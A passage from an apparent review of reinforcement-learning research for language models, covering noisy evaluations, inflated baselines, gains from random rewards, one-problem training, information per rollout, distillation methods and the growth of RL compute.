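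Evaluation settings can change scores as much as luck does. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computer cluster moved them by up to 8 points.

### Retesting published models

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models on six mathematics benchmarks with the same software and hardware. They tuned the sampling settings for each model and averaged ten runs on the smallest benchmarks and three on the others. The table shows some of their results as percentages.

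| Model | 2024 AIME | 2025 AIME | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill 1.5B, before further RL | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, before RL | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before RL | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |

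The 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill is a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on solutions written by R1. The Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over it on several benchmarks, but showed no significant gain in the retest. Of the models trained from R1-Distill with RL, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues trained Oat-Zero with Dr. GRPO and reported a score of 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, or 13 of 30 questions. That score came from a single pass that always used the most likely next token. In the retest, the model averaged 28.0% with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Sampling luck can hardly explain a 15-point gap, so the difference probably comes mostly from the evaluation settings.

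RL still made a large difference to models that had not already learned from R1's solutions. Oat-Zero gained 15 points on MATH500, and Open Reasoner Zero gained 19 and also beat Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the same model. Oat-Zero's gain on the 2024 AIME didn't carry over to the 2025 exam, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting. That is plausible, but the model solves only two or three of the 30 questions on the newer exam, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

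Retests can also be too strict. One lists STILL-3 among the models without a significant improvement, although it gained 6 points on the 2024 AIME. The standard error of that difference is about 2.3 points if only variation between runs is counted, so the gain on those 30 questions was probably real. There is much less reason to expect a similar gain on other questions, since STILL-3 gained only 1.7 points on the 2025 exam.

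### Baselines that were too low

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) checked seven widely shared papers on RL for language models. It compared each paper's score for the base model with the score in Qwen's official releases or in the Hochlehnert retest. Most of the papers had reported much lower scores. In several cases, the base model's properly measured score was higher than the paper's score after RL.

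Two of the seven papers show how large the effect can be. One reports that RL with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's score on MATH500 by 29.1 points, from a starting score of 49.4%. The starting score was 64.3% in the retest, and measured from there the gain is about 14 points. In the other paper, Wang and colleagues report that RL on a single problem raised the 1.5-billion-parameter version from 36.0% to 73.6%. That base model scored 51.7% in the retest, which would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to about 22.

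These corrected gains are rough because they compare a base model under one evaluation with a trained model under another. The better settings might raise the trained model's score too. Chandak and colleagues used published scores instead of rerunning the trained models, and they acknowledge that it isn't fully fair to compare a score obtained with worked examples in the prompt to one obtained without them. One of them, Prabhu, also worked on the Hochlehnert retest, so the two critiques aren't independent.

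*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the Qwen base models did much worse on MATH500 when each question was in the official chat format. During RL, Qwen2.5-Math 7B's score mostly returned to the level the untrained model reached without that format. Oat-Zero's gain of 15 points, measured with the same evaluation before and after training, is close to the corrected figure of 14.

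### Why random rewards can raise scores

The paper with the 49.4% baseline is also the source of the strangest result in this literature. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with GRPO for 300 steps and replaced the correctness check with progressively worse rewards. These were the gains on MATH500:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
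| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A known incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Training Qwen with rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, although random rewards contain no information about mathematics. Such faulty rewards mostly failed on Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. On the 2025 AIME, which is more recent than the models' training data, the faulty rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

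Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code in its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the others. RL raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even with random rewards. This change can explain only part of the gain. If accuracy with and without code stayed the same, using code in every answer would raise the score by 11.5 points, to 60.9%. Changing the prompt helped nearly as much as training. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team found that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points compared with Qwen's default prompt.

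Later work has narrowed the result's scope and partly explained it, but the explanations conflict. Shao and colleagues attribute it to GRPO's clipping rule. With random rewards, the average update should be zero, but clipping restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so training strengthens the model's existing tendencies. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues showed this bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions, where GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start and the plain policy gradient did not.

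Wu and colleagues attribute the original result to contamination. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math 7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen's rate was zero on a benchmark published in May 2025. They then repeated the RL experiments on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. This is good evidence that the model learns something from correct rewards that it doesn't learn from random ones, but weaker evidence that contamination explains the original result, because the new problems were long decimal calculations, which differ from competition mathematics in more than being uncontaminated.

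Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They calculate that the clipping bias is too small to teach the model anything useful, and report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models too. They argue that random rewards harm a stronger model less because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. But they also tested mainly on MATH500, so their results can't rule out contamination for every model.

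The most informative retest is *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026), which tested OLMo-2 on newly generated problems. OLMo-2 has public checkpoints from throughout its pre-training, and the researchers trained two checkpoints on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. One came from the end of ordinary pre-training, and the other from shortly after the start of the next stage, which uses more task-focused data. With rollouts from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. Memorisation can't explain these gains because the test problems were new, and neither can differences in rollout quality, because both checkpoints learned from the same rollouts.

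Their experiment also shows how much a reported gain can depend on the choice of run. With rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint started at 13.5%. The best of its 16 runs reached 80.0%, so a paper that reported only that run could have claimed a gain of 66.5 points from coin tosses. The average gain over all 16 runs was 4.5 points.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the cause unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. Several causes probably contribute, in proportions that vary between models. Whatever the causes, a 20-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math 7B on MATH500 is almost no evidence that a new RL method is good, because random rewards can produce one too. Shao and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, warning in a February 2026 revision of their paper that such gains don't reflect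 genuine improvements in ability.

### Training on a single problem

Wang and colleagues trained on many different problems, one per run, and almost all of them raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more. The problem they examine most closely asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The base model could already do nearly all the work this problem requires. In 128 attempts, it gave the more accurate answer of 12.7 in 57.8% of cases and the rewarded answer of 12.8 in only 6.3%. Success on this problem reached nearly 100% within 100 training steps, but scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps. The 73.6% score came from training on a different problem. Training on these two problems together gave an average of 36.6% over six benchmarks, about the same as the 35.9% from training on 1,209 problems.

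Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the answer format explains much of the gain from training on some single problems, and a similarly large part of the gain from training on the full dataset. In their experiments, a few problems, including one about a sail, improved results beyond what the format fix explains. They also got a gain of 27.4 points on MATH500 with no correctness reward, using only a loss term that encourages varied output.

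One-problem training has held up better on Qwen than on other models. Wang and colleagues reported an improvement for one small Llama model, but when Shao and colleagues tried the method on several model families, it worked consistently on Qwen and often failed on the others. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue that such surprising results depend on how well the base model already fits the task. Their experiments also show that model family alone doesn't explain the difference. Faulty rewards helped a Llama model, but on only two types of task, and the model almost never used code on either. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (January 2026) reported that training on one artificial problem combining several subjects did better than training on larger datasets across various reasoning benchmarks.

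Even if the result is entirely real, it saves data, not compute. Wang and colleagues filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight rollouts per copy, for 1,024 rollouts per step. Over 1,400 steps, that makes about 1.4 million rollouts of one problem.

### Real gains that nobody publishes

Noisy tests can also miss real gains, and these misses are harder to measure than false gains are. If AIME scores have a run-to-run standard deviation of 4.8 points, a researcher would need about 20 runs of each model for a 3-point gain to be twice its standard error. Short tests also miss methods whose benefits appear late in training, as they did for larger batches and longer rollouts in the ScaleRL experiments.

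Small gains are also unexciting to publish, even though they can add up. Four independent improvements that each multiply effective compute by 1.2 would together roughly double it. Gains in RL often overlap, so the true total might be lower, but a laboratory with enough compute to test combinations could find the ones that add up.

The leading companies have that compute, but they also have good commercial reasons to keep the results private. A company that halves its training costs benefits more if its rivals don't know how. DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax have published important parts of their recipes, but a company can choose to publish only what it no longer needs to protect. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate, so unpublished claims from their employees deserve caution too.

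The retests are a good reason to discount large gains reported for small Qwen models, but they provide very little evidence about what the leading companies have found and not published.

### Which comparisons deserve weight

A convincing comparison of two RL methods would have most of these features:

- The researchers spend similar effort tuning both methods, and train for long enough to see whether the early leader stays ahead.
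- They use the same evaluation before and after RL, with a prompt and answer format that suit the base model.
- They repeat the training as well as the evaluation. Ten evaluations of one trained model, the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend for small tests, can't show whether a second training run would have turned out the same.
- They report the average of all runs, and choose checkpoints in advance or on separate problems.
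- The test has hundreds of problems, which the researchers either generated themselves or took from a source newer than the model's training data.
- The gain appears in at least two model families and is clearly larger than the gain from random rewards.
- They release the trained models and their individual answers, so that others can check the scoring.

Few published comparisons come close. The ScaleRL study meets several of these conditions, but it relied mainly on one dataset and one 8-billion-parameter model.

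## How much a model can learn from each rollout

All the loss functions compared so far give each rollout a single score. If the checker returns only right or wrong, a 12,000-token rollout provides just one yes-or-no signal for training. Some researchers conclude that RL wastes most of its compute, and that a method that extracted more information from each rollout could be many times more efficient.

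### At most one bit

A bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If the model succeeds with probability p, a success carries −log₂ p bits and a failure carries −log₂(1 − p). The average per rollout is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per rollout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
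| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

A rare success provides a lot of information but happens so seldom that the average per rollout is tiny. The formula is symmetric, so a model that succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per rollout. These near-certain outcomes produce the groups with no signal in GRPO.

In pre-training, by contrast, the model always sees the correct token and learns −log₂ p bits from it, where p is the probability it gave that token, so it learns most when its prediction was worst. The essay *bits per sample*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, adds that success rates should be measured on a log scale, because scaling laws suggest that going from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes about as much compute as going from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. On that scale, a pass-or-fail reward is informative only in a narrow band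 near the end of training. This is a strong argument against training a language model from scratch with RL, but it matters less for developers who start from a capable base model and choose problems that it sometimes solves.

### Ord's estimate

The formula for H(p) doesn't include rollout length, so longer rollouts give less information per token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord estimated that RL gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training does.

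For pre-training, Ord starts from 16 bits per token, roughly the information needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. A partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so he estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of training. For RL, he assumes a pass-or-fail reward, which provides at most 1 bit per rollout. He assumes rollouts of 10,000 tokens for early reasoning models, based on figures for DeepSeek's models, and guesses 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour or more.

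These inputs give ratios of 30,000 and 3 million, so the published range is loose, and its lower end fits rollouts of only a few hundred tokens. The calculation also assumes that a token takes the same compute in both kinds of training. Under the 2-and-6 rule, an RL token takes 8 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 in pre-training. Generation also leaves chips idle, so the gap per GPU-hour is somewhat larger than the gap per token. Rollout length is the most uncertain input because the leading companies rarely publish theirs. Rollouts have probably grown longer since. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a blog post from July 2026, describes rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens as common.

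Ord's figures are upper limits on the information a model receives, and it may learn less than the limit in either pre-training or RL. He expects the low rate in RL to reduce breadth more than depth. RL would still make a model very good at the tasks developers choose, but with fewer of the unplanned improvements elsewhere that came with pre-training. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* makes a separate claim about how much RL compute a given gain in scores requires.

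### Why "inefficient" doesn't mean "easy to improve"

A low information rate shows that there is room for improvement, but not how to achieve it. A pass-or-fail checker gives no information beyond that result, so getting more from each rollout requires another source, such as an error message, a worked solution or a better model. Each of these has its own drawbacks and can be wrong.

Some bits are also more useful than others. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used about 5.3 million rollouts, or about two thirds of a megabyte at one bit each. That was enough to raise the AIME score of a 660-billion-parameter model by 62 points. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* offers an explanation, which it calls speculative: every bit in RL concerns success at the chosen task, whereas most bits in pre-training concern the wording of unrelated text. A few such bits are enough, but only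 if the base model is already close to the right behaviour.

*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports experiments consistent with this. LoRA trains a model by leaving its original parameters fixed and adjusting a small add-on. An RL run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each could supply at most 320,000 bits. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned as well with the smallest add-on, which has 3 million parameters, as it did with full training. In supervised fine-tuning, where every token carries information, small add-ons ran out of capacity and fell behind. The results suggest that RL makes a small change to the model. LoRA mainly saves memory and doesn't make that change quicker to find, because the model still has to generate every rollout.

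RL on its own rollouts may also teach a model things that imitation can't. A developer could instead fine-tune the model to reproduce its successful rollouts, which provides a training signal at every token. The same blog post claims that this works worse than RL, which would mean that information per token isn't decisive, but it cites no experiment. As part of a larger study, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 800 correct solutions that it had written without help. Its score went from 54.8% to 51.0% on the 2024 AIME and from 37.9% to 40.0% on the 2025 exam, which they regard as no significant change. RL with GRPO also gained little, raising the 2024 score to 56.0%.

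A model's own text contains nothing new to that model, which helps explain why self-imitation fails. The only new information is which rollouts passed. RL also uses this information, and it learns from the failed rollouts that imitation discards.

### Critics, step rewards and rubrics

The older methods for learning more from a rollout score its parts separately. A learned value function, such as the critic in PPO, estimates the chance of success from each point in the rollout. If the estimate drops from 0.6 to 0.2 after one step, the software can penalise that step without penalising the steps around it. *bits per sample* points out that a good estimate could also replace the final reward before the rollout ends, which would save the compute needed to finish it.

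But a critic learns from the same pass-or-fail rewards, so it can only apply information from earlier rollouts to later ones. Its errors also bias the updates, and it requires a second network. In the small number-puzzle experiment, PPO did no better than GRPO. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* claims more broadly that value functions perform poorly for language models.

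A process reward model that gives a yes-or-no grade to each of 20 steps could supply up to 20 bits per rollout. That information usually comes from people who labelled individual steps or from another model. The grader can also be expensive, as in Wilhelm and Kao's tests, and it can be easy to exploit, which is why DeepSeek avoided learned graders in its reasoning training.

A graded rubric splits the final judgement into separate criteria, such as whether a program compiles, handles empty input and runs fast enough. Ten independent pass/fail criteria could provide up to 10 bits of information, but real criteria overlap, since a program that doesn't compile fails nearly all of them. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very fine-grained score.

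Rubrics should help most on hard problems. If four rollouts all fail a pass-or-fail test, the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. If the same rollouts meet 2, 2, 2 and 6 of a rubric's ten criteria, the last gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it alone had passed the test. However, the model may learn to meet easy criteria without getting any closer to solving the problem.

None of these results establishes that critics, step rewards or rubrics save compute. The most encouraging evidence for finer scoring is the small comparison in which dividing a rollout's reward among its parts beat GRPO by 5.5 points.

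### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In the ordinary version, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. If the student later makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it reaches a situation that its training didn't cover, and the errors compound. On-policy distillation avoids this problem because the student does the writing. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, describes the procedure:

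1. The student writes a rollout, as in RL.
2. The teacher processes the text in a single pass, and the software records the probability it gives to each token.
3. Each token gets an advantage of log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).
4. Ordinary RL software updates the student with these advantages.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the token's advantage is −2.3. If the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero. In one of the lab's examples, a student missed a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The phrases that led to the error received heavy penalties, but the wrong final answer received none because it followed predictably from the earlier text. The method works without a checker and can use unfinished rollouts.

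On-policy distillation has reportedly used much less compute than RL or ordinary distillation. Thinking Machines Lab cites Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models, in which RL took 17,920 GPU-hours to raise a model's score on the 2024 AIME from 55.0% to 67.6%, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. In the lab's own replication, on-policy distillation raised a model's score from 60% to 70% with 9 times less compute than ordinary distillation if the teacher's text already exists, and 30 times less if the teacher still has to generate it. Both figures depend on an extrapolation, because the lab fine-tuned on 400,000 examples and estimated that ordinary distillation would need about 2 million to reach 70%.

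The largest figure, 50 to 100 times, comes from a different experiment. The lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model with RL, then used the trained model to teach the original base model. RL took 70 updates to reach its AIME score, and distillation matched that score in fewer than 10. The rest of the saving came from shorter rollouts and smaller batches.

This is about as close as anyone has come to directly testing the information argument, since both runs had the same starting model and target behaviour. Grading every token gives a rollout of several thousand tokens thousands of times as many scores as a pass-or-fail reward does, while compute fell by a factor of 50 to 100. Richer feedback clearly helps a great deal, but the ratio of bits overstates the saving, even when the right behaviour is already available to copy.

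The teacher was available because the lab had already done the RL run. If RL takes 100 units of compute, distillation adds 1 or 2 more, so it doesn't reduce the compute needed to train the first model to reach the new level. The lab itself describes RL as mostly a search for good strategies, which distillation can skip once RL has found them. The comparison of 1,800 with 17,920 GPU-hours leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. In the replication, the teacher was the finished Qwen3-8B, so the student was catching up with a more fully trained model of its own size.

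On-policy distillation can fail even with a good teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that it succeeds only if the two models reason in compatible ways and the teacher offers abilities that the student hasn't already met in training, so a higher score alone isn't enough. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog summary of research on the method's failures, calls the token-by-token estimate surprisingly brittle on long tasks.

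Fu, Huang and colleagues see a shared shift towards on-policy distillation (OPD) in public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5. In July 2026, LMSYS announced a version for the Miles training framework in *OPD Support in Miles*. Developers can use it alone or with GRPO or PPO.

### Using the model as its own teacher

A developer with the best model has no stronger model to use as a teacher. Self-distillation instead gives one copy of the model extra information, such as a worked solution or an error message, and uses that copy as the teacher. A second copy, without the extra information, learns to give similar probabilities to each token.

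*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used expert demonstrations as the extra information. On a tool-use task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time with a demonstration in its input. On science questions, self-distillation beat direct imitation of the demonstrations by 4 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 7 points for one with 14 billion. It also preserved more of the models' earlier abilities.

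The method needs about 2.5 times as many FLOP and four times as much running time as imitation, because the student has to generate rollouts. It can still use less compute than GRPO, since it needs one rollout per prompt instead of a group. Shenfeld and colleagues present it as a complement to RL, because it requires demonstrations while RL requires a reward. A 3-billion-parameter model could not use the demonstrations well enough to beat plain imitation. The method was also poor at turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length.

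When a program crashes in a coding task, the environment returns an error message and often the input that caused the crash, but GRPO reduces all this to a score of zero. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) proposes SDPO, which uses this feedback. SDPO adds the error message to the model's input, together with a successful rollout from the same group if there is one, and recalculates the probability of each token in the original attempt. Tokens that become less likely get negative advantages. This requires another pass over existing text but no extra generation, so by the first section's arithmetic it raises the compute from 8 to about 10 FLOP per parameter per token.

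On 131 programming-contest problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with a well-tuned GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the rollouts. After accounting for SDPO's extra pass, and assuming rollouts of equal length, that is a compute multiplier of about 3.2. This figure is inflated because it was measured at the end of GRPO's run, when its learning curve was levelling off. Training also used the same 131 problems as the final evaluation, with half of the test cases, so the result is more evidence of faster learning on those problems than of better programming in general.

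The error messages and the successful rollouts each contributed. After 60 steps, the model scored 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful rollouts alone and 48.3% with both. SDPO still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token scores into one number per rollout, so some of the gain came from the content of the feedback rather than from scoring each token separately.

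Gains varied more on science questions and tool use, where the only extra information was the model's own successful rollouts. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. SDPO scored higher in seven of the ten comparisons, but one of them, the Olmo model on chemistry, accounts for about two thirds of the average gain. In that comparison, SDPO took 50 minutes to reach the score that GRPO reached in five hours.

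Error messages don't always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tried SDPO on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast GPU code. The model scored 26.3% with execution feedback and 30.4% without it, and it did better without feedback in all three runs. The rewards on this task were already more detailed than pass or fail, which may have left less for the feedback to add.

Feedback can also come from a stronger model. In *MulFeRL* (2026), GPT-4o writes the critiques, so the model being trained may be learning partly from GPT-4o's abilities.

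### Why self-distillation can harm reasoning

SDPO can make a model worse at mathematics. When Kim and colleagues put full solutions in the teacher's input, their 7-billion-parameter model lost about 40% of its score on the 2024 AIME. They trace the drop to the model using fewer words that express doubt, such as "wait" and "perhaps". Without the solution in its input, the model wrote an average of 13,054 tokens per problem, including about 180 of these words. With the solution, it wrote 1,873 tokens, including about nine. A model that already has the answer can skip the checking, but a student trained to match it also skips the checking without having the answer.

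Plain fine-tuning had the same effect. Training on 800 of the short solutions, all correct, cut the AIME score from 54.8% to 20.2%, whereas training on the 800 unguided solutions did little harm.

Hübotter and colleagues saw the same shortening and considered it an advantage. It probably was one in chemistry, where the GRPO-trained model often repeated the same reasoning. Kim and colleagues suggest that brief, confident reasoning is enough for a narrow set of similar tasks, but that mathematics tests contain unfamiliar problems, where a model needs to notice its mistakes. They reduced the damage, but did not eliminate it, by leaving the reasoning out of the solution given to the teacher.

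Evidence on how model size affects these gains also conflicts. The SDPO study and the study on demonstrations both found larger gains with larger models, which make better use of extra information. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) found the opposite for a version of self-distillation that gives the teacher a written solution. Its gain over the base model fell from 3.05 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 1.98 at 4 billion and 0.14 at 8 billion.

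When restarted from partway through failed attempts, the smallest model reached the right answer 37% of the time alone and 77% with the solution in its input. For the next smallest, with 4 billion parameters, the figures were 50% and 67%, so the solution added less. Yet about 70% of the rollouts used for training never reached a right answer, and on those the teacher relies most on information that the student can't have. The student can at best match the teacher's average behaviour over all the solutions the teacher might have received.

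Hossain and colleagues restored the gain to between 3.2 and 3.8 points by training almost entirely on attempts with verified answers. This took 512 rollouts per step, compared with 32 for the original method, which offsets much of the advantage of feedback that takes little compute. The two studies may not actually conflict over scale, because the SDPO study compared its method with GRPO on programming, while Hossain and colleagues compared theirs with the base model on mathematics. The mathematics tests were three small competition sets, so a decline of three points is suggestive at most.

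### Savings for followers and savings at the frontier

The methods differ in what a developer must already have:

| Method | Source of the extra information | Use for the developer with the best model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value function | Earlier rollouts | Yes, if the estimates are accurate |
| Step rewards and rubrics | Human labels or a grading model | Yes, if the model can't fool the grader |
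| On-policy distillation | A model that already has the ability | Only to copy abilities between its own models |
| Self-distillation from demonstrations | Experts or known solutions | Yes, where good solutions exist |
| Self-distillation from feedback | The environment and the model's own successes | Yes |

On-policy distillation has the largest reported savings, mainly for companies with weaker models. A company that trails the best open-weight model can copy many of that model's abilities for a small fraction of what RL would cost. To do this, it needs the probability that the stronger model assigns to each token, which it can calculate for an open-weight model but not for a closed one that returns only text.

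The leading developer can use on-policy distillation to spread the compute used for RL across several models. If it trains one model for 100 units of compute and distils the result into four others for 2 units each, the five models take 108 units instead of 500. Its best model still needs as much compute as before, so for forecasts of the most capable systems, the compute multiplier of on-policy distillation is close to 1, even if it is 10 or more for a company catching up. The leading developer may also benefit indirectly, since it can train specialist models separately with RL and combine their abilities in one model.

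Self-distillation from feedback is a better candidate for gains at the frontier, particularly on problems no model can solve yet. The model can learn from error messages starting with its first attempt, whereas a pass-or-fail reward gives it nothing to learn from until it succeeds. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on programming problems so hard that the base model had less than a 3% chance of solving each one within 64 attempts. SDPO, which updates the model on the feedback from each failure, found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

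It is uncertain whether this holds for much larger models. The main SDPO experiments used models with up to 8 billion parameters. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* also tried self-distillation on a 120-billion-parameter model. It worked with the prompt alone, and adding execution feedback again brought no improvement.

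## What more RL compute buys

A developer can also raise a model's scores by generating many more rollouts, even if the model learns no more from each one. The leading companies have done this on a large scale since late 2024. How much they gain depends on how quickly scores rise with RL compute and how long RL compute can keep growing faster than the rest of their training budgets.

### How large the runs have become

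According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 2.66 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, or 180,000 per trillion tokens. All of V3's post-training, including RL, took only 5,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek then used about 100,000 GPU-hours of RL to turn the same base model into R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the pre-training compute, which agrees with the V3 figures.

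The share is probably smaller in FLOP, because chips do less arithmetic per hour when they generate text. Epoch AI assumes that RL uses 5% to 20% of a chip's theoretical maximum, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training. On that assumption, R1-Zero's RL took between 2 × 10²² and 7 × 10²² FLOP. Pre-training V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴, so the share is roughly 0.6% to 2.4%.

OpenAI has disclosed ratios of training compute but no totals. It said that o3, released four months after o1, used ten times as much. Epoch AI argues that this comparison almost certainly refers to RL compute alone. On OpenAI's chart, the earliest version of o1 used one ten-thousandth of the compute of the final o3 and already scored about 25% on the AIME, which would be very unlikely if that compute covered all of its training.

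Khatri and colleagues describe a similar leap from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which RL compute roughly equaled pre-training compute. If the chart is to scale, RL compute went from a few percent of pre-training compute in R1-Zero to roughly equal in Grok 4 in about six months, though the two models come from different companies.

A good reasoning model doesn't always need much RL of its own. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10²³ FLOP for RL, less than 1% of the pre-training compute of its original base model, and that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01%. Both had learned from solutions written by other reasoning models, so they benefited from RL that DeepSeek and OpenAI had already done. The RL compute used to train a follower's model is therefore a poor guide to how much the first developer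 needed.

### Why RL could grow faster than everything else

When RL uses a tiny share of training compute, a company can increase RL compute tenfold by moving a few chips from other work. The table shows how much this tenfold increase raises the total compute for training one model, if pre-training stays the same.

| RL compute before, as a share of pre-training | RL compute after | Increase in total training compute |
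| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 times |

The first two tenfold increases in RL compute together only double total training compute. The third requires more than five times as many chips, or five times as long on the same chips. After that, RL compute can't grow much faster than the company's total training compute.

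In May 2025, Epoch AI used this reasoning to forecast that the fast growth in RL compute would soon end. RL compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, while the compute of the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. At tenfold every four months, RL compute would grow 250 times as fast as total compute over a year, closing a hundredfold gap in about 10 months and a thousandfold gap in about 15. Epoch AI's best guess was that RL would catch up by 2026 if the frontier was then somewhere near DeepSeek's R1.

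The forecast's starting point for R1, 6 × 10²³ FLOP or about 20% of V3's pre-training compute, was probably too high. The GPUs that trained R1-Zero couldn't have done that much 16-bit arithmetic in 100,000 GPU-hours, even at full theoretical speed. The comparison is rough because R1 and R1-Zero are different models, but they started from the same base. If the estimate was too high by a factor of 8 to 34, as the utilisation figures suggest, correcting it would delay the forecast date by only five to eight months, because RL compute is growing so fast.

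### Has RL caught up with pre-training?

At some companies, RL compute has become comparable to pre-training compute, at least for particular models. Besides xAI, the clearest case is Cursor, which makes programming software. Cursor reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) that it had scaled RL 20 times further on the same pre-trained model, and that post-training used more compute than pre-training the base model had. If nearly all of the post-training was RL, the previous version had used at least 5% as much compute for RL as for pre-training. The twentyfold increase in RL may therefore have only about doubled total training compute.

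Once RL uses more compute than pre-training, another large increase in RL compute has to come mostly from increasing total compute. Cursor's next step is consistent with this. When it announced Composer 2.5, Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute.

The evidence is thinner for the largest developers. Ord judged in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were probably close. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that increases in RL compute were producing major gains in capability. Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, said that more than half of its training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning,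 Scale AI Says*). Those figures cover only Scale AI's own work, and its customers could divide their compute quite differently.

Epoch AI's forecast therefore looks about right for the companies that have given figures. The fast growth can't have continued. If OpenAI's RL compute had kept growing tenfold every four months after o3's release in April 2025, its RL runs would have been about 30,000 times larger by October 2026. Even if o3's RL took only a tenth as much compute as its pre-training, those runs would have used about 3,000 times o3's pre-training compute.

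### Ord's comparison of RL and inference

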